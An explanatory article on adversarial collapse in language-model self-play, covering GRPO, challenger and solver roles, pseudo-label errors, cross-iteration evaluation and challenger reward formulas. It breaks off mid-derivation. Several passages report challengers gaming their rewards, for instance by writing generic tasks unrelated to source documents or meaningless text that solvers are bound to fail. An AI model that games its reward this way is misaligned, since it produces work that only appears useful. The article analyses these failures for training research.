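# Adversarial collapse in language-model self-play

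## How one model sets tasks and another learns to solve them

Adversarial collapse is a training failure that can occur when a language model learns from tasks it writes itself. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes problems. Another copy, the solver, attempts them and learns from the results. If the problems get harder faster than the solver improves, the solver succeeds less and less often, until it has hardly any successes to learn from.

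Researchers call this kind of training self-play, a name familiar from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. It appeals to language-model developers largely because problems with reliable answers are expensive to write, and much of any fixed collection soon becomes too easy for an improving model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use the term for any training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. This includes a "zero-data" version that starts with only a pretrained model.

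Language-model self-play may lack the clear outcome of a game like chess, where the rules determine who has won. A mathematics problem that a language model has just made up may have no answer, or several, and nobody has written down the right one. Many failures in self-play come from this uncertainty about the right answer and have little to do with problems being too hard.

### Learning from checked answers

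A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It can continue a text plausibly, but it hasn't yet been trained to answer questions well. Reinforcement learning is one way to train it. The model attempts a problem, a program called a verifier returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. The model isn't given worked solutions, so it must already reach correct answers some of the time for the algorithm to have anything to reinforce.

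Most self-play systems make the adjustment with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The older algorithm PPO needs an additional network to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops that network: the model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm scores each answer against the others. In a group of G answers, the answer with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

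Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an answer more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable. The full objective also limits the size of each step and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

GRPO compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards on that problem do not change the model.

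Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when k of G answers to a problem are right, the update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and its size scales with σ, which here equals √(k(G − k))/G. This value is largest when the answers split evenly and falls smoothly to zero as they approach unanimity. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group is unanimous, or "silent", with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, a common choice, this probability is less than 1 percent when the solver's pass rate is one half, but 43 percent when it is one in ten, 66 percent at one in twenty and 92 percent at one in a hundred.

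Groups that carry no gradient are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44 percent of groups of eight would carry no gradient. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a training run in which the share reached 85 percent at the worst point. Larger groups reduce the share but require more attempts. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the solver's pass rate p approaches zero, the group size needed to keep the probability of no gradient below a fixed level grows in proportion to 1/p. A problem that the solver passes a tenth as often therefore needs about ten times as many attempts.

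A solver trained with GRPO learns fastest from problems it gets right about half the time. A fixed set of problems runs out of these as the solver improves, and in most self-play systems the challenger's job is to supply new ones.

### One iteration of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that many later papers use as their baseline. The system starts with two copies of one base model and no data. The tasks are mathematics problems, with answers short enough for a program to compare. Training repeats in iterations, each with three stages.

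The first stage trains only the challenger. The challenger writes a batch of questions, and the solver, its parameters frozen, answers each one ten times. There is no answer key, so the system treats the solver's most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. The pass rate is the share of the ten answers that match it. The challenger's reward is highest when the pass rate is one half, and is reduced for questions that closely resemble others in the batch. GRPO, applied here to questions rather than answers, then compares rewards across the batch and makes the kinds of questions that scored better more likely.

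Next the system builds a training set. The updated challenger writes 8,000 questions, the solver again answers each ten times, and a majority vote again supplies the pseudo-labels. The system keeps only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. This difficulty band excludes a question with nine matching answers because it is too easy to be of much use. A question with two matching answers may be too hard, but it could equally be ambiguous or have a wrong pseudo-label, so the band also works as a crude quality check. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average on mathematics benchmarks fell only from 48.06 to 47.35, while the average on general reasoning fell from 30.41 to 24.26.

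The challenger is then frozen while the solver trains with GRPO on the selected questions. The solver receives a reward of 1 if its answer is identical to the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The challenger trains against this improved solver at the start of the next iteration.

Three iterations of the procedure raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, from 42.58 to 49.07 across seven held-out mathematics benchmarks, after which the score declined. Training the challenger accounts for much of the gain. A solver trained on questions from an untrained challenger averaged 44.36, compared with 48.06 after one full iteration.

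The pseudo-label is the weak point, because a solver that gives the same wrong answer seven times out of ten produces the same training signal as one that gives the right answer seven times out of ten. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in place of an answer key and found that 79 percent of the pseudo-labels were right in the first iteration and 63 percent in the third. The "pass rate" in R-Zero therefore measures how often the solver agrees with itself, and it can change without any change in the solver's skill.

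### A checker that runs the code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the vote by using short Python programs. Every task comes from a triplet of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of the triplet and must predict the output (deduction), find an input that would give a certain output (abduction), or write a program that fits the examples it sees (induction).

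Here, a Python interpreter both screens tasks and checks answers. When the challenger proposes a program and an input for a deduction task, the interpreter runs them. If the program crashes, the task is rejected; otherwise, the program's output becomes the correct answer. The interpreter thus acts as a validity gate, deciding which tasks may enter the training pool. It also acts as a verifier, testing the solver's response against the result of real execution. This makes the label for an intricate program as trustworthy as the label for a simple one, which a majority vote cannot offer. However, a successful run does not show that a task is worth attempting, because the task may still be trivial, pointless or far beyond the solver.

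Absolute Zero also differs from R-Zero in using one model for both roles, and the prompt determines which role it plays. To discourage repetition, the prompt for proposing tasks includes a few earlier ones and an instruction to produce something different. After each batch, a single update trains the model on the rewards for both proposing and solving. The method raised the benchmark averages of Qwen models specialized for code by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

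When the challenger and solver share parameters, the solver can't be held fixed while the challenger trains, because every update to one changes the other. It is hard to tell from Absolute Zero alone whether this does harm, but Huang and colleagues tested a shared model in R-Zero. Its pseudo-labels were less accurate from the start (63.4 percent correct in the first iteration, against 71.0 percent with two models), and its benchmark average peaked at 47.31 after one iteration, while the two-model version kept improving through the third. They guess that a model that sets its own questions becomes overconfident about the answers. If so, the harm comes from inaccurate pseudo-labels, and the result is weak evidence about a shared model whose labels come from an interpreter.

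Other systems can check tasks that are neither arithmetic nor code. Liu and colleagues have the challenger act inside a simulated environment, such as a virtual household. The challenger must first complete its own task, which shows that the task can be solved, and the state in which it leaves the environment becomes the test of the solver's success. For questions with no single right answer, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained judge model to score each response. Chen and colleagues rank such signals by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is stronger.

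The challenger is also called a proposer, questioner, conjecturer, setter or, in software engineering, a bug injector, but the role is the same.

### What adversarial collapse is

The challenger and solver are only partly opponents. Chu and colleagues describe their version as "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum". The challenger is rewarded when the solver scores badly, but loses reward for repetitive or malformed tasks. R-Zero's challenger gets no reward for a question on which the solver's answers rarely agree with one another. In principle, the two models should improve together.

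Adversarial collapse occurs when task difficulty rises faster than solver skill, so that pass rates on current tasks keep falling from one iteration to the next and learning stalls. Pass rates can also fall in a healthy loop, so a decline counts as collapse only if the solver stops improving. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching for information, the solver's reward rose and later dipped slightly because the challenger had learned to write harder questions, but the solver's scores on held-out benchmarks kept improving.

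Under GRPO, the solver learns nothing from a task when every attempt in the group fails, which happens more often as pass rates fall towards zero. The solver then improves more slowly, and the tasks can move further beyond its ability unless the challenger's reward or a difficulty band brings them back. The challenger can also lose its learning signal. In an experiment from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the solver became nearly deterministic, so that it either always solved a problem or never did. Neither outcome earned the challenger any reward, so it had little left to learn from. The solver's loss of variety caused this, rather than rising difficulty, but a challenger whose every task is too hard would face the same shortage.

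The general idea is older than language-model self-play. *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets With Prediction Methods* (2017) describes it for adversarial networks, where training alternates between two opposed objectives. If one side becomes more powerful, the process becomes unstable and the network can suddenly "collapse". The closest statement for challengers and solvers is in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), where the challenger plants bugs in software for the solver to repair. The paper argues that a sufficiently intelligent challenger has dominant strategies that leave the solver learning nothing useful. This argument does not require pass rates to keep falling, though, because the challenger aims for a particular solve rate above zero.

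The phrase "adversarial collapse" has no known originator in the sense used here, and the papers use several other terms. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) refers to "optimization instability" and "performance collapse". *OCNR*, a paper on rewarding novelty in self-play, uses "iteration-collapse" for performance that first improves and then degrades. Liu and colleagues use "reward collapse" only for the silent GRPO group. Terms that refer to falling performance don't specify its cause, and researchers have documented at least four causes besides runaway difficulty.

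### Four failures with other causes

The opposite of adversarial collapse is drift towards tasks that are too easy. Pass rates climb towards 100 percent, and groups of attempts at the same task give no training signal because every attempt succeeds. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) reports a task generator that settled on very easy string manipulations. Nearly all its tasks were valid, but the solver got 88.6 percent of them right on all eight attempts.

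In a small experiment for a Stanford course report, *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, Allen and Stäblein trained two half-billion-parameter models, a challenger and a solver, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When the updates were large and loosely constrained, the challenger drifted toward puzzles that the solver almost always got right. Small, tightly constrained updates led to puzzles that were too hard, and the solver passed 17 percent of attempts on the steps that had usable puzzles, against a target of 40 percent. But most of the challenger's puzzles had no solution, and a batching fault cut off its reward on 71 percent of steps, so this was not a clean case of adversarial collapse.

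Unsolvable puzzles are an example of another failure, the invalid task, where the solver fails because no correct answer exists, so greater skill would not help. After Allen and Stäblein fine-tuned a challenger on about 400,000 examples, it followed the puzzle format almost perfectly, but only about a fifth of its puzzles had solutions. Tasks can also be well formed but irrelevant. In *SCOPE* (2026), which generates tasks from documents, a challenger without quality checks exploited its reward by writing generic tasks unrelated to the source. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) calls the validity gate the binding constraint on stability, because removing it led to irreversible collapse under every reward design tested.

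When the solver's attempts converge on a wrong answer, the majority vote labels it correct and training reinforces it. The pass rate can then hold steady or even rise while real skill declines. Fan and colleagues argue that such errors spread and grow across iterations. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader form of this problem, called "concept drift", in which repeated self-play amplifies a model's existing biases and makes it less factually accurate.

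Finally, repetitive tasks stall learning, whatever their difficulty, because they give the solver little new to learn. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Diversity Illusion", in which training signals look varied but fall into recurring underlying patterns. *OCNR* identifies a similar drift towards problems the solver has already learned, even in systems that encourage varied wording.

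These failures can also worsen one another, which makes it hard to blame a bad run on a single cause. Harder questions are the most likely to split or mislead a majority vote, and Huang and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels to this. In a loop without a verifier, rising difficulty therefore tends to bring more wrong labels, and either could hold the solver back.

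## How to tell that the tasks are outrunning the solver

A pass rate depends on both the solver and the tasks, and training logs usually record each solver's pass rate only on the tasks from its own iteration. If the rate drops between iterations, the tasks may be harder, the solver may be worse, or the challenger may have started writing tasks with no right answer. The drop may also be intended. R-Zero rewards its challenger most when half of the solver's answers agree, so a pass rate that starts above 50 percent should drift down towards it.

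The solver's accuracy also depends on when in the training cycle it is measured. In a run by Yu and colleagues, training alternated between five steps for the challenger and ten for the solver. The solver's accuracy dropped sharply at steps 11, 21 and 31, when new batches of questions arrived. Anyone comparing step 20 with step 21 would think a collapse had begun. Comparing the same point in successive cycles avoids this mistake.

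The pass rate alone can't show whether tasks are getting harder or turning into nonsense, because a challenger rewarded for the solver's failures can cause them either way. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a challenger whose reward is the negative of the solver's score. The paper uses a penalty for straying from the original model, partly to stop the challenger from writing meaningless text that the solver is bound to fail. Chu and colleagues likewise warn that a reward for difficulty alone may produce malformed tasks or near-duplicates.

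A difficulty band can hide the problem. R-Zero's band keeps agreement on the selected questions at 30 percent or higher, however hard the challenger's questions have become. If the questions were becoming too hard for the solver, fewer of the 8,000 candidates would pass the filter, so that count would be the better warning.

### Running every solver on every iteration's tasks

The most direct way to tell whether the tasks have become harder or the solver has become worse is to save the solver and a sample of tasks at each iteration, then run every saved solver on every sample. If the same solver scores lower on later samples, the tasks have become harder or more defective, and if later solvers score higher on the same sample, the solver has improved. A training log records roughly the scores of each solver on tasks from its own iteration.

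Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of the iteration-j solver on the iteration-i tasks. The change along the diagonal from iteration 1 to iteration 3 then splits exactly into two parts:

A(3, 3) − A(1, 1) = [A(3, 1) − A(1, 1)] + [A(3, 3) − A(3, 1)]

The first bracket is the effect of new tasks on an unchanged solver, and the second is the effect of a new solver on unchanged tasks.

Huang and colleagues published a cross-table for R-Zero, using Qwen3-4B-Base. They took 200 questions from the challenger after each of the first three iterations and scored the answers against GPT-4o's. The figures in the table are percentages.

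| Questions from | Base model | Iteration-1 solver | Iteration-2 solver | Iteration-3 solver | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 79 |
| Iteration 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 69 |
| Iteration 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 63 |

The iteration-1 solver scored 59.0, 53.0 and 47.0 on the successive sets, a drop of 12.0 points due to the change of tasks. The iteration-3 solver scored 50.5 on the last set, 3.5 points higher than the iteration-1 solver. The 8.5-point drop from the iteration-1 solver's score on the first set to the iteration-3 solver's score on the last therefore combines a 12.0-point loss from harder tasks with a 3.5-point gain from the improved solver.

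The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the solver changes first, accuracy rises 2.0 points on the iteration-1 questions (from 59.0 to 61.0), then falls 10.5 points when the questions change to those from iteration 3. In either order, changing the tasks affected accuracy several times as much as changing the solver. By this measure R-Zero's tasks were outrunning its solver. This was not yet adversarial collapse, because the solver's accuracy on questions from its own iteration fell by only 1.0 point between iterations 2 and 3, and its average on held-out benchmarks was still rising.

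All of these figures are imprecise because the samples are small. With 200 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points, and the difference between scores on two separate sets has a standard error of about 5. The 12.0-point fall is therefore about 2.4 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The solver's gain of 3.5 points is seven questions out of 200 and could easily be chance.

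Some of the apparent rise in difficulty may also reflect a loss of familiarity, because the iteration-1 solver had trained on questions from the iteration-1 challenger. Compared with its score on the iteration-1 questions, the base model did better on the iteration-2 questions and only 4.0 points worse on the iteration-3 questions. The solver's score fell much further because it started so high. It beat the base model by 11.0 points on the iteration-1 questions, but by only 0.5 points on the iteration-2 questions and 3.0 on the iteration-3 questions.

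The table also includes only questions within R-Zero's difficulty band, so it would not show whether the challenger was writing more and more hopeless questions. Huang and colleagues also treated GPT-4o's answers as always correct. If GPT-4o makes more mistakes on later questions, it will mark more correct answers wrong, and those questions will look harder than they are. The choice of reference may matter a good deal. In a separate check with 500 questions and Gemini as the reference, Huang and colleagues found pseudo-label accuracies of 71.0, 56.2 and 48.8 percent for the same three iterations. These were well below the figures with GPT-4o, though accuracy fell in both checks.

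Huang and colleagues read the last two diagonal scores, 51.5 and 50.5, as a sign that the challenger was hitting its 50 percent target. But that target applies to agreement among the solver's own answers, while the table measures correctness, and agreement can stay on target while correctness falls. Suppose the solver gives its most common answer five times out of ten on each of 100 questions. Agreement is then exactly 50 percent, and the challenger earns the full reward for difficulty whether the most common answer is right on 79 of the questions or only 63. In the second case, training would reinforce a wrong answer on 37 questions instead of 21.

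### A case where the solver kept pace

In *π-Play*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a larger cross-table for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their challenger gathers facts with a search engine and builds each question around an answer it has found, so the labels don't depend on the solver's votes. With 2,000 questions per set, the standard error is about 1.1 points.

| Questions from | Base model | Step-50 solver | Step-100 solver |
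|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 27.5 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| Step 100 | 27.0 | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| Step 150 | 22.9 | 45.1 | 53.3 |

The score on the diagonal of the cross-table barely moved, from 57.1 to 57.3, because two changes cancelled out. The step-50 solver scored 5.2 points lower on the step-100 questions than on the step-50 questions, and the step-100 solver scored 5.4 points higher than the step-50 solver on the step-100 questions. A flat pass rate is therefore as ambiguous as a falling one, since it would look the same if neither model had learned anything.

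As in R-Zero, the estimate of difficulty depends on which solver answers the questions. The step-50 solver scored 12.0 points lower on the step-150 questions than on the step-50 questions, while the base model scored 4.6 points lower and the step-100 solver 5.1. In both systems, the solver that had just trained on the earliest questions gives the largest estimate. It is therefore safer to test several fixed solvers, including at least one that never trained on the challenger's tasks.

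A smaller comparison can still show whether the tasks are getting harder. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) sampled 800 deduction questions from different points in an Absolute Zero run and gave them to the trained seven-billion-parameter model and its untrained base. They found that the challenger wrote harder questions as training went on. A Python interpreter supplied the answers, so wrong labels can't explain the result.

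Training can supply some of the measurements. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a fifth of each iteration's training problems come from a store of earlier ones, and the system updates their solve rates from the solver's latest attempts. If the solver does better on old problems but worse on new ones, the new ones are probably harder, whereas if it does worse on both, the solver has probably declined. However, the solver may have already trained on the old problems, so it may do better on them partly because it remembers them.

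### Other signs and their blind spots

The share of groups in which every attempt fails comes closest to measuring lost learning directly, because GRPO gets no learning signal from those groups. The average pass rate is a poor substitute. An average of 50 percent can mean that the solver passes each task half the time, so almost every group contains both passes and failures, or that it always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, so it learns nothing from any group. The share of all-fail groups doesn't show why the attempts failed, because it rises when tasks are too hard, when they are impossible, and when the solver's answers vary so little that it repeats the same wrong one.

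Counting valid tasks helps identify the impossible ones if the validity check is sound, but it doesn't measure how hard the rest are.

A problem's length and apparent complexity are easy to measure but often misleading guides to its difficulty. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write mathematics problems for one another. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of advanced theory, which 17 of the 19 solved. It also wrote a two-sentence problem about colouring the corners of a 12-sided polygon, which only 11 solved. The topology problem looks harder, but a solver that recognizes the standard method can more or less follow it to the end. The colouring problem requires the solver to find a way of counting first.

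Wording alone can also lower scores. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite standard algorithm problems until a panel of four other models failed. Automated checks were meant to ensure that the answers and the complexity class stayed the same. The average accuracy of 12 models fell from 86.0 to 56.4 percent on problems with efficient solutions, and from 61.4 to 41.9 percent on NP-complete problems, for which no efficient algorithm is known. A measure of the underlying algorithm would not change. However, human reviewers rejected 20 of 480 sampled statements as unfaithful to the original.

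More specific measures of structure can work better. In *SCOPE*, the challenger's early tasks often needed only the source document. By the third iteration, the challenger was looking up further facts and building tasks around them, so the solver had to find those facts too. Counting the documents a task requires would detect this change, but it wouldn't show whether the solver could still solve the tasks.

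Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Low entropy can be a sign that a solver's attempts have become too alike for GRPO to compare, but a decline in entropy is weak evidence of a problem by itself. Chae and colleagues found that entropy fell during ordinary Absolute Zero training, which does improve the model. Entropy stayed higher in a three-billion-parameter run with a frozen challenger, probably because the model received fewer updates.

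A falling pass rate counts as collapse only if learning stalls, so held-out scores are needed to identify it. But these scores alone don't show why learning stalled. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, its total over seven benchmarks was 250.0 after the second iteration and 249.7 after the third. Tasks that were too hard could cause such a plateau, but so could tasks that were too easy or too repetitive, or a model near the limit of what the method can teach it. R-Zero's held-out average fell after the third iteration, and the scores alone don't show why that happened either. Benchmarks may also miss progress on skills they don't test.

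### Testing whether the difficulty is real

A cross-table can show that a fixed solver fails more often on newer tasks, but flawed tasks would also make it fail more often. Three benchmarks in which models write tasks for one another offer ways to distinguish harder tasks from flawed ones. None of them trains a challenger and solver together, so they don't provide examples of collapse.

*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept the solver fixed and varied the author, the coding agent that creates the tasks. The author adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. The solver, also a coding agent, reviews the change without being told that there is a bug. It succeeds only if its revised code passes the project's existing tests, the tests for the feature and a sealed set of tests for the bug. A task enters the benchmark only after a fresh session of the author has fixed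 the bug using the same information that the solver will get.

Three successive versions of one model, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, wrote tasks for the same 15 projects, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted them all. It failed 1 of 12 tasks by GLM-5.1, none of 13 by GLM-5.2 and 6 of 14 by GLM-5.3. Its failure rate was 4.0 percent on tasks by the two older versions combined and 42.9 percent on tasks by the newest.

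Several checks suggest that these failures reflect real difficulty. The three versions produced a valid task in 30.8, 40.6 and 37.8 percent of their attempts, so the rate fell only slightly where the difficulty jumped. GLM-5.3 wrote more security bugs, but even among security bugs, the solver failed five of the seven by GLM-5.3 and none of the six by older versions. Minn and colleagues also examined 50 failures from the benchmark's main tournament in which only the sealed tests had failed. They judged 45 to be genuine misses, three to be valid repairs that the tests had wrongly rejected, and two to be unclear.

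The samples are small, and the 95 percent interval for GLM-5.3's tasks runs from 21 to 67 percent. The entry test also limits what the experiment can show about collapse, because an author can only submit bugs that it can repair itself.

The tournament also shows why the choice of fixed solver matters. Opponents failed in 17.9 percent of the turns in which they attempted a task by Kimi-K2.7-Code, yet a separate reference solver, GLM-5.2, passed all 13. Nine of the ten agents that tried another task failed it, though eight of those nine had inspected or reasoned about the faulty condition. The visible tests conflicted with the written description, and five of the agents dismissed the problem as a minor documentation issue. Minn and colleagues count the bug as genuine, but the task tested whether agents could resolve a conflict in the specification more than whether they could find a bug.

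Hints provide another test, because a good hint should turn many failures into successes if a task is hard but sound. In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 90 small interactive programs, each with a hint, and had every model attempt every program with and without the hint. The difference between the two pass rates is the "hint lift". Each model then saw how the others had played and revised its programs once. After the revisions, the pass rate without hints fell from 84.9 to 78.5 percent, while the hint lift rose from 6.3 to 13.4 points. The pass rate with hints was therefore about 91 percent before the revisions and 92 percent after. The revised programs were harder to work out, but models could still solve them with the hint.

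Hint lift does not prove that a task is valid. Each program had four starting configurations, making 360 cases in total. In three cases, all nine models failed without the hint. With the hint, eight models solved one of these cases and four solved each of the other two. Two auditing models found a winning sequence of moves for all three cases, but the cases were judged invalid both by those models and in a manual review. One possible reason is that the hint supplies information the task should have contained. A low hint lift is also ambiguous, because the hint may be bad. Hints from the strongest models turned 17.7 percent of the weakest models' correct attempts into failures.

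Higher hint lift went with larger learning gains in a small experiment by Jin and colleagues, who trained copies of Qwen3.8-27B on programs by four different authors. Before training, Qwen's hint lift on the four authors' programs was 17.5, 10.0, 10.0 and 5.0 points. After training, the average gains on held-out benchmarks were 2.0, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.1 points, in the same order. The smallest gain came from programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had written the hardest programs of all nine models. Raw difficulty was therefore a poor guide to what the solver could learn. However, four authors are too few to establish a rule, and with 40 pairs of attempts per author, a lift of 5.0 points means a net gain of two successes.

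MathDuels estimates skill and difficulty together. Xu and colleagues used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which a solver of skill s passes a problem of difficulty d with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d)))

The pass rate depends only on the gap between the solver's skill s and the tasks' difficulty d, and it is one half when the two are equal. Testing a solver only on its own iteration's tasks therefore gives s − d, but not s or d separately, so a falling pass rate could mean that the tasks got harder or that the solver got worse. Testing many solvers on the same problems makes it possible to estimate every solver's skill and every problem's difficulty on one scale.

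R-Zero's cross-table gives a rough illustration if each set of questions is treated as a single problem. The iteration-1 solver scored 59.0 percent on an earlier set and 47.0 percent on the last one, so its gap fell from 0.36 to −0.12, which means difficulty rose by 0.48. A later solver scored 50.5 percent on the last set, a gap of 0.02, so skill rose by only 0.14.

The Rasch model assumes that each problem has the same difficulty for every solver and that solvers differ only in overall skill. Self-play seems to violate this assumption. In the π-Play table, the step-150 questions are 0.48 harder than the step-50 questions for the step-50 solver, but only 0.24 harder for the base model and 0.21 for the step-100 solver. A single difficulty score would hide the effect of familiarity. The model also can't distinguish a broken problem that no solver gets right from a very hard one. Xu and colleagues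 therefore used a separate verifier to check every problem that at least one solver had failed, and removed 11 of the 570 problems before fitting the model.

### Matching the signs to the failure

No single measurement identifies adversarial collapse, but the possible causes should produce different patterns across several measurements. The table shows the pattern expected from each cause acting alone, though real runs may mix several. "Pass rate" means the rate the system itself measures on current tasks, and the scores of old and new solvers are those measured against correct reference answers.

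| Cause | Pass rate | Old solver on new tasks | New solver on old tasks | Held-out scores | Most telling check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy rise in difficulty | Steady or slightly lower | Falls | Rises | Rise | The solver's gain roughly offsets the harder tasks |
| Settling at the target | Falls, then levels off | Falls at first | Steady or rises | Rise | The rate stops near the value that the challenger's reward favours |
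| Adversarial collapse | Keeps falling | Falls steeply | Rises little, then stops | Stall | All-fail groups spread among tasks known to be valid |
| Solver getting worse | Falls | Steady | Falls | Fall | Scores drop even on unchanged tasks |
| Invalid tasks | Falls | Falls | Steady | Stall or fall | Audits reject more tasks, and stronger solvers fail them too |
| Wrong pseudo-labels | Steady or rises | Steady or falls | Stalls or falls | Stall or fall | Labels match an outside reference less often |
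| Drift towards easy tasks | Rises towards 100 percent | Rises | Steady | Stall | All-pass groups become common |
| Repetitive tasks | Steady or rises | Steady | Rises only on similar tasks | Stall | New tasks share a few underlying patterns |

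## What the challenger is rewarded for

The solver's pass rate can fall towards the challenger's target without anything being wrong, but the target depends on the reward formula. Under some formulas the reward is highest at a pass rate well below one half, and under at least one it keeps rising as the pass rate falls to zero.

### Four reward formulas

Let p be the solver's pass rate on a task. The simplest way to reward difficulty is to set the challenger's reward to 1 − p, the solver's failure rate.

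In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues give the challenger a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate, if the solver passes some attempts and fails others, and 0 otherwise. Since 1 − p is already 0 when every attempt passes, this rule only changes the reward for tasks the solver always fails, which drops from 1 to 0.

R-Zero's reward, before the deduction for repetition, is

1 − 2|p − ½|

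which rises in a straight line from 0 at either extreme to 1 at a pass rate of one half.

The last formula comes from Self-play SWE-RL, or SSR, the bug-planting system that Wei and colleagues describe in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. A bug that fails the system's automatic checks earns −1. A bug that passes them earns −a if the solver repairs it in every attempt or in none, and otherwise earns

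1 − (1 + a)p

Wei and colleagues set a, which can be between 0 and 1, to 0.8. If a were 0, the formula for bugs that pass the checks would be the same as Absolute Zero's.

| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure difficulty | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| SSR, valid bugs, a = 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.82 | 0.1 | −0.62 |

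Only comparisons within a row matter, because training compares a challenger's tasks with one another. SSR gives 0.1 for a 50% pass rate and Absolute Zero gives 0.5, but this difference alone doesn't mean that SSR encourages such tasks less.

A challenger rewarded only for difficulty gets the most for impossible tasks. A puzzle with no solution receives a reward of 1, more than any puzzle from which the solver could learn. Absolute Zero and SSR give no reward for a task the solver fails on every attempt, and both check tasks before the solver sees them. In Absolute Zero, a proposal that yields no valid task counts as a formatting error, and the challenger loses a point. SSR's checks require the project's tests to pass on the original code and some of them to fail once the bug is in place. Every accepted bug can therefore be repaired by restoring the original code, though the solver may have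 no realistic way of finding that repair.

R-Zero can reward the challenger for impossible tasks, despite the 0 in its first column, because its p measures only agreement among the solver's answers. The most common answer always matches itself, so with ten readable answers p can't fall below 0.1. For a question with no correct answer, the challenger gets 0.2 if all ten attempts differ and the full 1 if five happen to agree. An ambiguous question that splits the solver evenly between two readings gets the same reward as a sound question of the ideal difficulty.

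A low reward also deters less than its value suggests, because GRPO scores each task relative to the rest of its group. Suppose a challenger trained with GRPO on SSR's reward proposes eight bugs. Six fail the checks and earn −1, while two pass but are never repaired by the solver and earn −0.8. The mean is −0.95 and the standard deviation about 0.087, so the two unrepaired bugs each get an advantage of +1.73, and training makes bugs like them more likely. Wei and colleagues chose a milder penalty for valid bugs of the wrong difficulty so that the model could still learn from them. This is sensible early in training, when valid bugs of any kind may be scarce. Once the group includes bugs that the solver sometimes repairs, the unrepaired ones rank closer to the bottom of the group.

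### The pass rate that earns the most

SSR's reward rises as the pass rate falls, then drops abruptly at zero. The challenger should not aim for the smallest pass rate above zero, though, because the system only estimates the rate from G attempts, usually eight. If the solver repairs a bug one time in a hundred, all eight attempts will usually fail, and the challenger will receive the penalty for a hopeless bug.

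Wei and colleagues show that the expected reward has a single peak at a pass rate above zero. For groups of eight, they estimate this pass rate from a plotted curve as "around 0.2". They don't give a formula for the peak, but one can be derived from the reward in a few lines.

Let p now be the true probability that an attempt succeeds, and let k be the number of successes among the G attempts. The expression 1 − (1 + a)k/G already equals −a when k = G, so it gives the right reward for every outcome except k = 0, where it gives 1 instead of −a. That is an overpayment of 1 + a, and it occurs with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Since k/G averages p, the expected reward is

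1 − (1 + a)[p + (1 − p)ᴳ]

The reward is highest where the expression in square brackets is lowest. Its derivative is 1 − G(1 − p)^(G − 1), which is zero at

p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G − 1))

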